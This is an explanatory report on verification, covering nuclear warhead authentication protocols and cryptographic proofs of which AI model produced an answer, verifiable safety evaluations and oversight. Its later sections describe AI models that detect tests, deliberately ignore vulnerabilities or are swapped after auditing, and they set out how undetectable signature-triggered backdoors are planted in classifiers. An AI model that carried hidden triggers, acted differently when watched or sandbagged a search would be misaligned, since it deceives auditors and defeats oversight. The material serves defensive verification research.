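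Glaser and Goldston presented two more remedies at Los Alamos in 2015. In one, a camera photographs the unwrapped detectors, and nobody develops the film at first. The host examines the detectors privately and, if they contain only noise, releases them to the inspector. The inspector then develops the film to check that the host hasn't changed anything, so the photograph works as a commitment. In the other, the host checks a share of the detectors and lets the inspector count the rest only if that share looks clean.

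These schemes protect an honest host from accidents, but they also help a cheating one. If it sees that its fake has failed, it can claim that the equipment was misaligned and withhold the results. The panel had similarly pointed out that letting the host hold back measurements weakens the benefit of the inspector's choice. A treaty could limit how many times a host may cancel a test and treat further cancellations as failures.

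The inspector also needs to know that the detectors work. The panel wanted the equipment to reject a known fake during the inspection, but a rejection can expose part of the preload. Philippe and colleagues instead let the inspector clear some detectors after the test and expose them again. *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* proposes that she make the detectors herself. Before the inspection, she shines a laser into each one from many points and angles and records the light patterns that come out. The random arrangement of the droplets would be extremely hard to copy, so she can repeat a few of these measurements at the host's site to confirm that nobody has swapped the detector. The host can X-ray the detectors and take a few apart.

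### How anyone knows the reference is real

The protocol shows only that the objects match each other, so it faces a physical version of the input truthfulness problem. The Sandia panel pointed out that if the reference is also fake, every object could be an empty container and still pass. The panel saw no way to avoid needing a reference warhead that the inspector trusts on other grounds.

Glaser and colleagues propose taking the reference warhead from a weapon in service. Vavrek and colleagues describe an unannounced visit to a randomly chosen launch site, where the inspector picks a warhead from a missile on active duty. A country that puts dummies on its missiles weakens its own deterrent, so a randomly picked warhead is likely to be real. The panel replied that a suspicious inspector might still wonder whether the host had installed a fake, and suggested picking several warheads and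 comparing them.

Suppose a tenth of the deployed warheads were fakes. A single random pick would give a false reference 10% of the time. If the inspector picked five and compared them reliably, they would accept a false reference only if all five were fakes, about once in 100,000 attempts. This reasoning fails only if the host has replaced nearly all its warheads of that type or can influence which ones the inspector picks. Both seem unlikely, but that is a judgement about how a military behaves, and no measurement can confirm it.

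The inspector must then be able to keep trusting the reference. In the published protocol, the reference must be present at every comparison, so the inspector needs seals and continuous custody, possibly for years, to be sure it is the same object. The panel asked whether today's warheads could instead be compared with the reference as it was on the day the inspector accepted it, but did not answer the question. Each type of warhead also needs its own reference. Vavrek and colleagues say that a full solution would require classified knowledge of how a country handles its stockpile. Princeton University (2016) listed obtaining and confirming the reference among the important unresolved questions.

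Researchers at the China Institute of Atomic Energy have tried to verify warheads without a reference. In *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm Based on Interactive Zero Knowledge*, Lyu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) train a neural network on simulated measurements to recognise real warheads of different designs under a zero-knowledge procedure. The Star's *China unveils world’s first AI nuke inspector* (2025) reported that the team had completed only the first step. The scheme would remove the custody problem, but both sides would have to trust the network and the simulations used to train it. Checking a neural network for hidden behaviour is probably no easier than checking the electronics that the bubble detectors were meant to replace.

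### Still no treaty, but better prototypes

No treaty has used an information barrier or a zero-knowledge protocol to authenticate a warhead. The published tests of the zero-knowledge and MIT methods described above used cubes, plates and other stand-ins, because universities can't obtain warheads.

*Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement* (Sweany, Marleau and colleagues, 2025) describes a zero-knowledge system that needs no neutron source, because it detects the neutrons the object itself emits. The system accepted a matching object and rejected one that didn't match, and the team designed its procedures with the acceptance requirements of nuclear facilities in mind. Peter Marleau, one of the protocol's main critics, had led the Sandia review and spent part of the following decade making a version of the protocol work.

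Information barriers have become simpler too. In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) built one for the MIT neutron method from a small number of large analogue parts. It counts only the neutrons in a few chosen energy ranges and never records the rest of the spectrum. Both sides should be able to examine it much more easily than a computer, although so far it is a proof of concept.

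Perry's proposal applies digital cryptography to the whole stockpile. Each warhead has a "passport", a chain of commitments that gains an entry whenever the warhead is moved, inspected or sent for dismantlement. With each new entry, the owner publishes a zkSNARK showing that the treaty allows the change, for example that the warhead has not gone to an undeclared site. Because each entry is tied to the one before, the owner can't rewrite the history. The other country can periodically demand that the owner open selected entries. The commitments combine an American and a Russian hash function, so they remain secure as long as either function does. Perry's team showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023.

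The entries come from the databases each country already uses to manage its warheads. Perry argues that these are likely to be accurate, because errors could lead to lost weapons and keeping a second, false database would be risky. This is a reason to trust the entries, but it doesn't prove they are accurate. A physical inspection could supply better evidence by checking that the object at a declared location is a warhead.

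Neither method solves the coverage problem, since both apply only to declared warheads. Glaser and Goldston list hidden warheads as a very important problem that their protocol doesn't address.

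## Proving which hidden model gave an answer

A company that sells access to an AI model keeps the model on its own computers, so a customer who sends a prompt can't tell which model wrote the reply. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes how a routing service could substitute a cheaper model to save money, or an attacker could tamper with the reply on its way out. The quality of the reply is weak evidence of whether either has happened. Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that outside evaluators can't confirm that the model they tested is the one customers get.

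A model, unlike a warhead, consists entirely of numbers, so its owner can use digital cryptography to commit to it and prove statements about it. The statement here is that the network whose weights the owner committed to produces a given output from a given prompt. In November 2026 Anthropic, with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, released FlashProve, an open-source prototype that proves such statements about very large models without revealing the weights.

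### Turning a network into arithmetic

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through dozens of layers. Most of the computation in a layer is multiplication by matrices of weights. The rest is non-linear steps, such as exponentials, which addition and multiplication alone can't reproduce. After the last layer, the model computes a score for every possible next token.

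In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) describe the building blocks that most proof systems for neural networks share. The first is a commitment to the weights. In a hash-based commitment, the provider encodes the weights with some redundancy, hashes the encoded numbers, and then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one short value remains. It publishes this value as the model's fingerprint. Later it can reveal a few of the encoded numbers and prove that they were used to compute the fingerprint.

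The calculation also has to use whole numbers, but models normally use floating-point numbers, the format that slowed down the satellite calculations. To multiply 0.37 by 1.42 in whole numbers, the provider stores them as 37 and 142 hundredths, multiplies them to get 5,254 ten-thousandths, and rounds the result to 53 hundredths. The provider also has to prove that the rounding is correct, by showing that 5,254 = 53 × 100 − 46 and that −46 lies between −50 and 49.

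For the non-linear steps, the provider and verifier agree on a table of inputs and outputs. Since e^0.53 is about 1.70, a table of exponentials in hundredths contains the row (53, 170). The provider must show that every pair it used is in the table, without showing which ones. Suppose the table has three rows, coded as the numbers t₁, t₂ and t₃, and the network used the first row once and the third row twice. The provider commits to the pairs it used and to the counts 1, 0 and 2, and then proves that

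(r − t₁)(r − t₃)(r − t₃) = (r − t₁)¹ (r − t₂)⁰ (r − t₃)²

for a random r chosen afterwards. An invented pair would add a factor on the left that no set of counts could produce on the right. The two sides would then be different polynomials, which agree at only a few points, as in the Prio system for checking hidden inputs.

### Checking a matrix product

Computing each entry in a matrix product means multiplying two lists of numbers term by term and adding the results. A protocol called sumcheck lets a verifier check the sum without calculating it. Suppose the lists are (1, 2, 3, 5) and (2, 1, 4, 3), and the prover claims the sum is 2 + 2 + 12 + 15 = 31.

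1. The prover splits each list in half and draws a straight line from each number in the first half to its partner in the second. This gives (1 + 2t, 2 + 3t) and (2 + 2t, 1 + 2t), which are the first halves at t = 0 and the second halves at t = 1.
2. It multiplies these term by term, adds the results, and sends the verifier p(t) = 4 + 13t + 10t².
3. The verifier checks that p(0) + p(1) = 4 + 27 = 31.
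4. The verifier picks a random t, say 3. The lists shrink to (7, 11) and (8, 7), and the prover must now show that their answer is p(3) = 133.
5. The same steps on the shorter lists give (7 + 4t)(8 − t) = 56 + 25t − 4t². Its values at 0 and 1 are 56 and 77, which add up to 133. At a new random t, say 5, the two lists have shrunk to the single numbers 27 and 3, and the formula gives 81, which is 27 × 3.

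The verifier needs only one number from each list, and only at the end. The prover supplies these numbers, 27 and 3, with a proof that they match its commitments.

A prover who claimed 32 would have to send a false formula in step 2. Two different quadratic formulas agree for at most two values of t, and in real systems the verifier picks t from so many possible values that it almost never picks one where they agree. At any other t, the prover is left with a false claim about shorter lists, and after the last round this becomes a multiplication that doesn't come out right.

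Each round halves the lists, so a sum of a million terms takes 20 rounds. The verifier can check a whole matrix product with a single sum by first combining the rows and columns at random. The prover adds random masks to its messages, because unmasked numbers like 27 and 3 would reveal a little about the weights each time.

The prover and verifier don't have to exchange messages either. The prover can hash everything it has sent so far and use the result as the next random t. It can't know t until it has settled on its message.

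### What FlashProve's proofs cover

Anthropic tested the system on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters whose weights anyone can download. Each of its expert layers contains 128 specialised blocks, called experts, and a router picks one for each token, so a token passes through only about 17 billion parameters. The journalist 孙 (2026) reports in *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* that the proof covers only the experts that ran, and shows that the router picked the right ones without revealing which.

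Pogorelec reports the following costs. The H100 is a data-centre graphics processor (GPU) from Nvidia.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | about 39 minutes, good for about 16 million requests |
| Customer's one-time download | 6.5 MB |
| Making proofs | about 110 tokens per second on one H100 |
| Proof for a request of 1,024 tokens | 18.78 MB |
| Checking a proof | about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 on one |
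| GPU time compared with ordinary inference | about 72 times, or 94 times at the heaviest load |

The figure of 110 tokens per second counts every token in the request, including the prompt. In the main test, each proof checked only the first output token and showed that it was the model's highest-scoring choice. Checking every token of the reply took no measurable extra time, as expected, because a model that processes a finished transcript calculates scores for the next token at every position in one pass. If only the checked reply tokens are counted, the speed was about 39 per second, which implies replies of about 360 tokens.

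Much of the speed comes from batching requests. A single proof took about 58 seconds, but a batch of 24 took 223 seconds, or 9.3 seconds each, because the proofs shared the work of opening the weight commitment. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, each proof in such a batch costs less than a cent. That is cheap for occasional checks, but proving every answer from a service that runs on 1,000 GPUs would require more than 70,000 additional GPUs.

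The figure of 72 is relative to the prefill stage of ordinary inference, in which a model reads a whole prompt at once. Writing a reply one token at a time usually takes more GPU time per token than reading, so the overhead is probably lower relative to the total GPU time for a long reply. The ordinary model also used 8-bit floating-point numbers, while the proved version used 4-bit weights and integer arithmetic.

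Because of that difference in arithmetic, the two versions will sometimes score different tokens highest. If they disagreed on one token in a thousand, about 30% of honest 360-token replies would fail a full check. To avoid this, a provider would have to serve exactly the whole-number version it proves. Most chatbots also choose tokens partly at random instead of always picking the highest-scoring one, so their proofs must fix the random numbers too. Otherwise, the provider could choose any plausible token it liked.

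The prompt and reply together can't exceed 1,024 tokens, or about 750 English words. Many ordinary requests are longer than this, and an AI agent working on a large program can use hundreds of thousands of tokens.

FlashProve also sends the reply first and proves it afterwards on separate hardware. As 孙 notes, a customer may therefore receive a malicious reply before anyone detects the tampering, and a later proof cannot undo a leak. For an important reply, a customer could wait for the proof. Making and checking one takes about 75 seconds, which is acceptable before running AI-written code but too slow for conversation.

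FlashProve hides the weights, the intermediate values and the choice of experts, but not the architecture. Meta has already published Maverick's architecture, so exposing it in the test revealed no secrets. A company that treats its architecture as a trade secret would have to disclose it to use FlashProve.

### What the guarantee rests on

FlashProve relies on hash functions, which should keep it secure against quantum computers (Razzaq, 2026, *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*). It aims for 128-bit security, meaning a cheat would need around 2¹²⁸ steps to have a good chance of forging a proof. The security argument treats the hash function's output as truly random, a standard assumption that nobody can prove for a real hash function.

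Hash-based proofs also avoid the trusted setup that some other proof systems need, in which somebody generates secret numbers and then destroys them. Anyone who kept a copy could forge proofs, so rivals using such a system would have to agree on who performs the setup and how to monitor them.

Even a sound protocol can fail if its software has mistakes. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own model, Claude, helped build FlashProve. Claude's choices can be hard to audit, so the team proved the main security guarantees (completeness, soundness and zero knowledge) in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

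The release includes two verifiers. The one written in Lean is slow, but the team has proved that it accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. The other, written in C++ for everyday use, agreed with the Lean verifier on every test proof. This is good evidence that the two behave the same way, but they could still differ on untested inputs.

Pogorelec explains that the system exists in three versions: the paper, the protocol in Lean, and the code that runs. The team doesn't promise that they match. Somebody has to read the Lean statements and confirm that they match the paper, because Lean checks whether a theorem follows, not whether it is the intended theorem. For example, a theorem that assumes 1 = 2 is valid whatever it concludes. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide to interpreting such claims, also says that Lean code is an important signal, but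 that readers need to run some tests first if an AI wrote it.

Nobody has formally verified the prover. A bug there can't make a correct verifier accept a false claim, so it poses little risk to customers. But it could omit or weaken the random masks and leak information about the weights. The model's owner therefore relies on code with no formal proof to keep the weights private.

### How the cost fell

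Until recently, proofs of inference worked only for small networks and had little practical use. ZKML, a system that Bing-Jyue Chen and colleagues presented in 2024, could handle a cut-down version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports a talk in which Chen said that the gap between proving and ordinary inference used to be many orders of magnitude. According to the talk, research over the past two years has narrowed the gap so much that real-time proofs for frontier models look increasingly plausible in the coming years.

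Xia and colleagues give two reasons why the gap was so large. AI chips are built to multiply 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while proofs use numbers of 31 to 256 bits. The prover also has to account for every intermediate value in the calculation, and the record of these values is much larger than the model. If it doesn't fit in a GPU's memory, the prover loses time moving data in and out.

The table combines figures collected by Xia and colleagues with those 孙 gives for the last two systems.

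| System | Model | Reported proving time | Time per token | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens | 0.39 seconds | one A100 GPU |
| zkGPT | GPT-2, 124 million | 21.8 seconds for about 32 tokens | 0.68 seconds | server without a GPU |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million | 86 tokens per minute | 0.70 seconds | server without a GPU |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 53 tokens per second | 0.019 seconds | one H100 GPU |
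| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens | 51 seconds | one DGX Spark desktop computer |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 223 seconds for 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | 0.009 seconds | one H100 GPU |

These times aren't directly comparable because the systems use different hardware, number formats and levels of security, and they don't all prove the same thing. zkLLM and zkGPT prove one pass through the network, while *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proves the generation of a whole reply.

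The closest comparison is between zkLLM and FlashProve, because Maverick's 17 billion active parameters are not far from zkLLM's 13 billion. FlashProve is about 40 times faster per token, though on a newer GPU. Its proofs are more than 90 times as large as zkLLM's, which are under 200 kB. zkLLM's proofs are so short because they use commitments based on elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer could break.

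VerInf had previously produced a proof for the same 400-billion-parameter model, on far less powerful hardware. That proof was 93.6 GB and took 17.7 hours to check. A customer with that much time could almost as well ask someone else to redo the computation, so the smaller proofs and faster checking matter at least as much as the faster proving.

Wang (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, built ZK-DeepSeek, a provable version of a DeepSeek model, by nesting proofs so that one proof confirms that earlier ones are valid. The start-up Attestable launched in August 2026 with $20 million in funding. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that its system can handle 16,000 tokens at a time, many more than FlashProve, but describes its speeds as early results on a single H100. For contrast, noze also cites a 2025 preprint that reported 150 seconds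 per token for an 8-billion-parameter model on one processor core.

### Proving a random sample

A provider doesn't have to prove every answer if it can't predict which ones the verifier will ask about. Suppose a fraction q of its answers come from the wrong model and the verifier demands proofs for m answers chosen at random. Each choice misses the false answers with probability 1 − q, so the chance of catching at least one is

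1 − (1 − q)ᵐ.

With q = 1% and m = 300, this is about 95%. If the provider proves one answer in a thousand and each proof costs 80 times as much as the answer, the total cost rises by only 8%.

The number of proofs needed depends heavily on how rarely the provider cheats.

| Share of answers that are false | Proofs needed for a 95% chance of detection | Answers served, if the provider proves 1 in 1,000 |
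|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 29,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 299,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 3 million |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 30 million |

Sampling therefore works well against a company that routinely substitutes a cheaper model, because the company must do so often to save much money, and a busy service would reach 300,000 answers quickly. But an attacker who alters one reply to one customer would escape detection 99.9% of the time.

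The provider must commit to its answers before it learns which ones the verifier will check. Otherwise it could run the real model only for those. When customers choose which answers to check, they already hold the replies, so the provider can't change them. When a regulator inspects a company's records, the company would need to publish a hash of its complete log before the regulator picks entries. In both cases, refusing to prove an answer must count as a failure, much as an inspected country shouldn't have an unlimited right to cancel warhead tests.

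A company can also hide false answers from the regulator by leaving them out of the log. Customers could help by comparing the replies they received with the published hashes. This check wouldn't expose a model that the company runs only for itself.

### Cheaper checks with weaker guarantees

Activation fingerprinting is one of several methods that avoid zero-knowledge proofs. The provider attaches a compressed record of some of the model's internal values to each reply, and the checker runs the same model over the finished transcript and compares its values with the record. This takes about as much computation as having the model read the text once, but Xia and colleagues point out that the guarantee is statistical rather than cryptographic. Floating-point results differ slightly from one chip or batch to another, so the checker has to tolerate small differences. A dishonest provider can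 hide small changes within that tolerance, for instance by steering the choice between two tokens with almost equal scores.

A bigger obstacle for rivals is that the checker needs the weights to run the model. Fingerprints are probably the better choice for most customers of an open model like Maverick, but if the weights are secret, only the owner or someone it trusts could do the checking, so rivals would again need a trusted inspector.

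Replicated execution, in which several providers run the same computation, has the same drawback because every provider must have the model. If their answers differ, a referee finds the first step where they disagree by repeatedly halving the range of steps to search. For a million steps, this takes about 20 comparisons, after which the referee recomputes only the disputed step. One honest provider is enough to expose the dishonest ones.

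*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) builds on methods that hide the customer's prompt from the provider, such as secure multiparty computation and homomorphic encryption. Because the provider can't tell a test from a real question, the customer can mix in small tests with known answers, and a provider that uses the wrong model will fail some of them. The tests add little computation, but the privacy methods make inference much slower than usual, and the possible attacks depend on which method the parties use. If the weights are secret, the test answers must come from the model's owner or from someone who used the model when its identity was certain.

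Secure enclaves are the fastest way to check a secret model, but so far only zero-knowledge proofs let an outsider do this without trusting a chip maker or another third party. For agreements between companies that already trust the same chip maker, these proofs may not be worth the extra time.

### What knowing the model is worth for safety

A valid proof shows that a reply came from the weights behind a particular fingerprint, but the fingerprint doesn't identify a model until somebody links it to a known one. A provider could commit to a cheap model, call it the flagship, and produce valid proofs for every reply.

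Evaluators can link a fingerprint to test results by demanding proofs while they test a model and including its fingerprint in their report. Customers can later check that their replies have the same fingerprint. This stops a company from submitting a well-behaved model for testing and selling a different one. Constantin lists this among the intended uses, along with letting regulators check that a provider's chips serve only approved models. A rule that every company must serve approved models is a separate limit, so each company can prove its own compliance alone.

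The fingerprint carries no information about how the model behaves. If the model gives dangerous advice, a proof confirms only that this model gave it. A proof of identity also doesn't help with models that recognise tests. Santos-Grueiro's test-detecting Llama model would have had the same fingerprint during and after the test.

Companies usually put their own instructions before a customer's prompt, and these can completely change the model's reply. The verifier needs the full input to check a proof, so a company would have to reveal its instructions or extend the proof to cover hidden ones. If the model can search the web or run programs, the proof covers how the model processed the results but not whether they were genuine.

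Anthropic also suggests proving that a model looked for something and didn't find it. According to 孙, one example is a proof that a model spent at least a million tokens examining a software change without finding a vulnerability. At 39 checked reply tokens per second, a million tokens would take about seven hours on one H100. The proof would be useful for showing that the company did not skip the search, but a model that was bad at finding vulnerabilities, or that deliberately ignored them, would produce an equally valid proof.

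Regulators could similarly ask for proofs that a company's chips were answering customers rather than training a stronger model. 孙 points out that such proofs show that the declared inference took place but can't rule out training elsewhere.

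## Proving a safety result about hidden weights

A developer that can prove a hidden model produced one answer can also prove that the model produced a thousand answers and that their total score is correct. The proof then supports a claim about the model's behavior, such as "this model refused 98% of the dangerous requests in the test".

### A score on a test

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, built the first system that could do this for almost any kind of model:

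1. The developer converts the model into a list of simple arithmetic steps and publishes a hash of the weights.
2. It runs the model on a public set of test questions.
3. For each answer, it makes a zkSNARK showing that weights with that hash produced it.
4. It publishes the answers and proofs, and anyone can check them and work out the score.

If the developer publishes all the model's answers, a rival can use them to train a copy of the model. The developer can avoid this by adding a proof that checks all the others and reveals only the score. But a single score can hide problems. South and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition system that is much more accurate on white and male faces than on others. An auditor who sees only the overall accuracy would miss this difference.

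The proofs were slow, and the prover needed a very large key file.

| Model | Parameters | Time to prove one output | Prover's key file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 seconds | 390 MB |
| Image generator | 1.07 million | 142 seconds | 16 GB |
| nanoGPT, a small language model | 250,000 | 2,781 seconds | 219 GB |

The language model took the longest despite having fewer parameters than the image generator, because proving time depends on the number of operations. Each token also needed its own proof, so a 100-token answer would have taken 77 hours on one machine. At FlashProve's speed, a 1,000-question test of a 400-billion-parameter model would take about 2.6 hours on one GPU, if each question and answer fit within its 1,024-token limit.

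### Choosing the questions after the commitment

If the test questions are known in advance, a model that has memorised good answers to them would get a perfect score with a valid proof, but could still behave badly on everything else.

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, prevent this by fixing the order of events:

1. The auditor announces how it will calculate the score and which scores are acceptable.
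2. The developer commits to the model's weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test texts and sends them to the developer.
4. The developer runs the model on them and proves the score.
5. The auditor checks the proof and whether the score is acceptable.

The developer can no longer change the weights by the time it sees the texts. An abandoned test has to count as a failure, as with proofs of single answers.

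The score is usually a loss, which measures how unlikely a text is under the model. If the model assigns probability p to a text, the loss is −ln p, so a probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01 and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. The auditor could test safety by writing dangerous requests followed by refusals and requiring a low loss on the refusals.

An average loss can hide a serious failure. Suppose the model gives refusal a probability of 0.99 on 99 out of 100 requests and 0.01 on the other. Its average loss is 0.056, about the same as if it had given refusal a probability of 0.95 on every request. The auditor can choose a different formula, such as one that includes the highest loss on any single request as well as the average.

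Liang and colleagues estimate that a proof for a 512-token text takes 41 to 59 seconds on an A100 GPU for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking the proof takes less than half a second. Committing to the weights of the smaller models takes two to three and a half minutes, but the developer does it only once per model. They calculated the proving times by adding up measurements of the main operations on made-up data, not by timing a complete proof for a real model. They warn against reading a certificate as a broader guarantee of safety.

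The developer has to see the questions to run the model on them, so the auditor needs new questions for the next model. This is also a problem if the questions contain dangerous knowledge. *NanoZK* (2026) describes a proof system that can hide a prompt from an outside auditor, but not from the company running the model. Secure multiparty computation and homomorphic encryption can hide the prompt from the company, but as *NanoZK* points out, they don't show an outsider which model ran. Hiding the questions from the developer and the weights from the auditor would take a combination of these methods.

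The auditor also needs to know that customers get the model it tested. South and colleagues describe a "Volkswagen scenario", after the carmaker whose diesel engines ran cleanly only during emissions tests. In it, a company trains a safer but less capable version of its model, publishes that version's test results, and sells the original. Comparing fingerprints exposes the switch, as long as some customers demand proofs. South and colleagues suggest paying customers who expose a false answer. If a proof costs the customer one cent and one answer in a hundred is false, a $1 reward would cover the cost on average.

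Every change to the weights also changes the fingerprint, so a company that updates its model weekly would have to repeat the test every week.

### Proving a property of every run

Engineers use model checking on computer chips, communication protocols and other systems when they need more certainty than testing can give. It proves that a system has some property in every possible run. The checker normally has to see the design, but *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that keeps the design secret while publishing the property and a function that helps to prove it.

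One of their examples is a program that opens a connection to another computer. It sends a message and waits for a reply. If none comes, it sends the message again and may wait up to twice as long. It gives up after three attempts. The property to prove is that the program never waits forever.

The proof uses a *ranking function*, which gives every state of the program a non-negative whole number. The number must never rise, and it must fall with every step spent waiting. It can't fall below zero, so the waiting must end.

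The developer publishes the ranking function and commits to the program's secret list of possible steps. Both sides then list every conceivable step that would break the rule, such as a waiting step that raises the function's value from 40 to 41. The developer proves in zero knowledge that the secret list contains none of them. The work required grows with the square of the number of states, and this method worked for up to about 3,600 states.

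A second method handles larger systems if the developer can write them as rules with linear conditions on whole numbers, such as "if the delay is above 0, reduce it by 1". To show that a secret rule never breaks the ranking, the developer must show that a certain set of inequalities has no solution. Farkas' lemma provides a short way to do this. If the set has no solution, the developer can always multiply the inequalities by suitable non-negative numbers and add them to get a contradiction. For example, x ≤ 3 and −x ≤ −5 add up to 0 ≤ −2. The developer then proves that it knows such multipliers without revealing them or the rule.

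The time and memory this method needs depend on the number of conditions to prove, not the number of states. For DHCP, the protocol that gives devices a network address, making the proof took 25 minutes and checking it took 3, whether the model had 3,600 states or 2 million. A scheduler for five processes had only about 1,200 states but 38,427 conditions, and the prover ran out of memory.

The published ranking function can also leak the design. In the connection example, anyone who reads it can tell that the program gives up after three attempts. Berrang and colleagues say that choosing properties and ranking functions that don't reveal too much is still an open problem.

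Tests of the methods covered protocols and schedulers but no neural networks. A large language model can't be written as a short list of linear rules, and nobody knows how to express "never helps to build a weapon" as a condition on its internal numbers. These proofs are probably more useful for the ordinary software around a model, such as a program that approves an agent's actions or shuts the agent down.

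Another approach is to prove that each output follows a published rule, regardless of how the model produced it. In *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026) propose that an AI system return each answer with a proof that it follows the rule, given a set of signed inputs. Before acting on the answer, the user records a commitment to it and to the proof on a ledger that nobody can rewrite, and opens the commitment only in an audit. Avni and colleagues built examples for tax calculations, self-driving cars and recommendations. The user doesn't have to trust the model, because an answer that breaks the rule has no valid proof. But the rule has to be one that a computer can check, which excludes free-form text, and the proof doesn't show that the inputs are genuine or that the rule is good.

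### Claims that rest on confidential evidence

Some claims depend on a judgement or measurement that a program can't make. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that designs a drug. A possible partner wants evidence that the molecule works, which requires laboratory tests. But anyone with a sample can also analyse the molecule's structure, which is the trade secret.

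The laboratory acts as an *oracle*, an outside source of answers that a computation can consult. Let x be the public claim, w the secret evidence and f the oracle. A public procedure D reads x and w, queries f, and accepts or rejects. The developer has to convince a verifier that it has some w for which D accepts. The verifier can also query the oracle, but must not learn w.

Chiesa and colleagues prove that no method can do this for every such procedure, even if the verifier has much more time than the procedure takes. To see why, imagine a table with a row for each possible molecule and a column for each test, filled in at random with passes and failures. With 20 tests and about a million molecules, each molecule has a one in a million chance of passing every test. The developer claims to know one that passes them all.

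A dishonest developer could pick a molecule that fails, pretend that it passed every test, and otherwise follow the honest procedure. It would send exactly the messages that an honest developer would send if the molecule had passed. The verifier can tell the difference only by testing the molecule, which requires knowing its structure. So any protocol that reliably catches this cheat must also reveal an honest developer's secret structure to the verifier.

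The result also covers debate, a proposed way to supervise AI in which two systems argue opposite sides before a judge. If both systems know the secret, a dishonest one can reveal it to the judge. If only one knows it, the opponent and the judge can pool what they learn, which puts them in the same position as the single verifier.

The theorem doesn't apply to a score that a program can calculate from the model's answers, because calculating it needs no oracle. The theorem also assumes random test results, so particular claims with more structure may still have private proofs.

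The problem goes away if the oracle signs its answers. The laboratory signs each result together with the molecule it tested. The developer then proves in zero knowledge that it has a molecule and validly signed results that would make the procedure accept. The verifier can check this proof quickly without querying the laboratory. Chiesa and colleagues prove that this works for every procedure and every oracle, assuming only a hash function for which nobody can find two inputs with the same hash. But the laboratory sees the molecule, and everyone has to trust it to sign only genuine results and protect its signing key.

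AI developers could use the same method when a safety test needs human judgement. Suppose experts read a model's answers to 1,000 dangerous questions and sign a verdict on each. The developer could prove that at least 980 of the verdicts were "harmless" without publishing the answers. It would have to commit to the full list of answers first. Otherwise, it could collect 2,000 verdicts and use the best 1,000. Rivals would still have to agree on the experts, who would see only the answers, not the weights.

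### Behaviour that tests can't find

To be 95% confident that a model fails on fewer than one in a million questions of some kind, an auditor would need to see it pass about 3 million of them, chosen at random. At FlashProve's speed, the proofs would take around 7,750 GPU-hours, or about $23,000 at $3 an hour. A large developer could afford that, but somebody would have to write 3 million questions that resemble the ones the model will get in use.

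Even this many questions wouldn't find a behaviour that someone has hidden well. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove the following for classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. If secure digital signatures exist, a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier so that

- anyone with a secret key can slightly change any input to get whatever output they want, and
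- nobody without the key can feasibly find even one input on which the original and the altered classifier differ, however they choose their queries.

In the paper's example, a bank hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The altered model checks whether the least important digits of an application, such as the cents in the loan amount, form a valid signature on the rest. If they do, the model approves the loan. Otherwise it behaves normally. The bank's tests never trigger the backdoor, because finding an input that does would require forging a signature. Seeing some doctored applications wouldn't help the bank make new ones either.

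Someone who could examine the altered network might notice the part that checks signatures, so Goldwasser and colleagues prove a second theorem for two simple training methods. The trainer follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. Under standard assumptions that certain mathematical problems are hard, no efficient test can tell the altered model from a clean one, even with full access to the weights and training data.

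These theorems don't show that any existing model has a backdoor, or that backdoors arise without someone planting them. The second theorem doesn't cover large language models trained in the usual way.

Many backdoors are also easier to find than these. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies attackers who plant a trigger only by labelling training examples. If a model can learn the trigger rule from a certain number of labelled examples, a defender with the same number can learn it too by running the same training. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the defender could reconstruct every backdoor that worked for the attacker.

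Kaneko's result gives little help to a verifier who can't see the weights, because it assumes a defender who has full access to the model and has already collected examples of the trigger. It also doesn't cover attackers who write the trigger directly into the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues' first theorem, which holds for any classifier, describes the position of a verifier who sees only proved answers. The same method should work on a language model, since a prompt also has room for a signature.

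Some defences don't require finding the backdoor. Adding random noise to each input can destroy a hidden signature, but only if the noise is larger than the changes the attacker makes. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a signature backdoor can survive a little more training. A trainer could also prove that it followed an agreed procedure with random numbers that it didn't choose alone, though producing the proof takes far more computation than the training itself.

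The main obstacle to proving that a model's objective is harmless is that no current test can determine the objective from the model's weights. Secrecy is a lesser obstacle, because a developer could in principle run any inspection program on its hidden weights and prove the program's output without revealing them. For now, a developer could prove only that the model passed an imperfect test.

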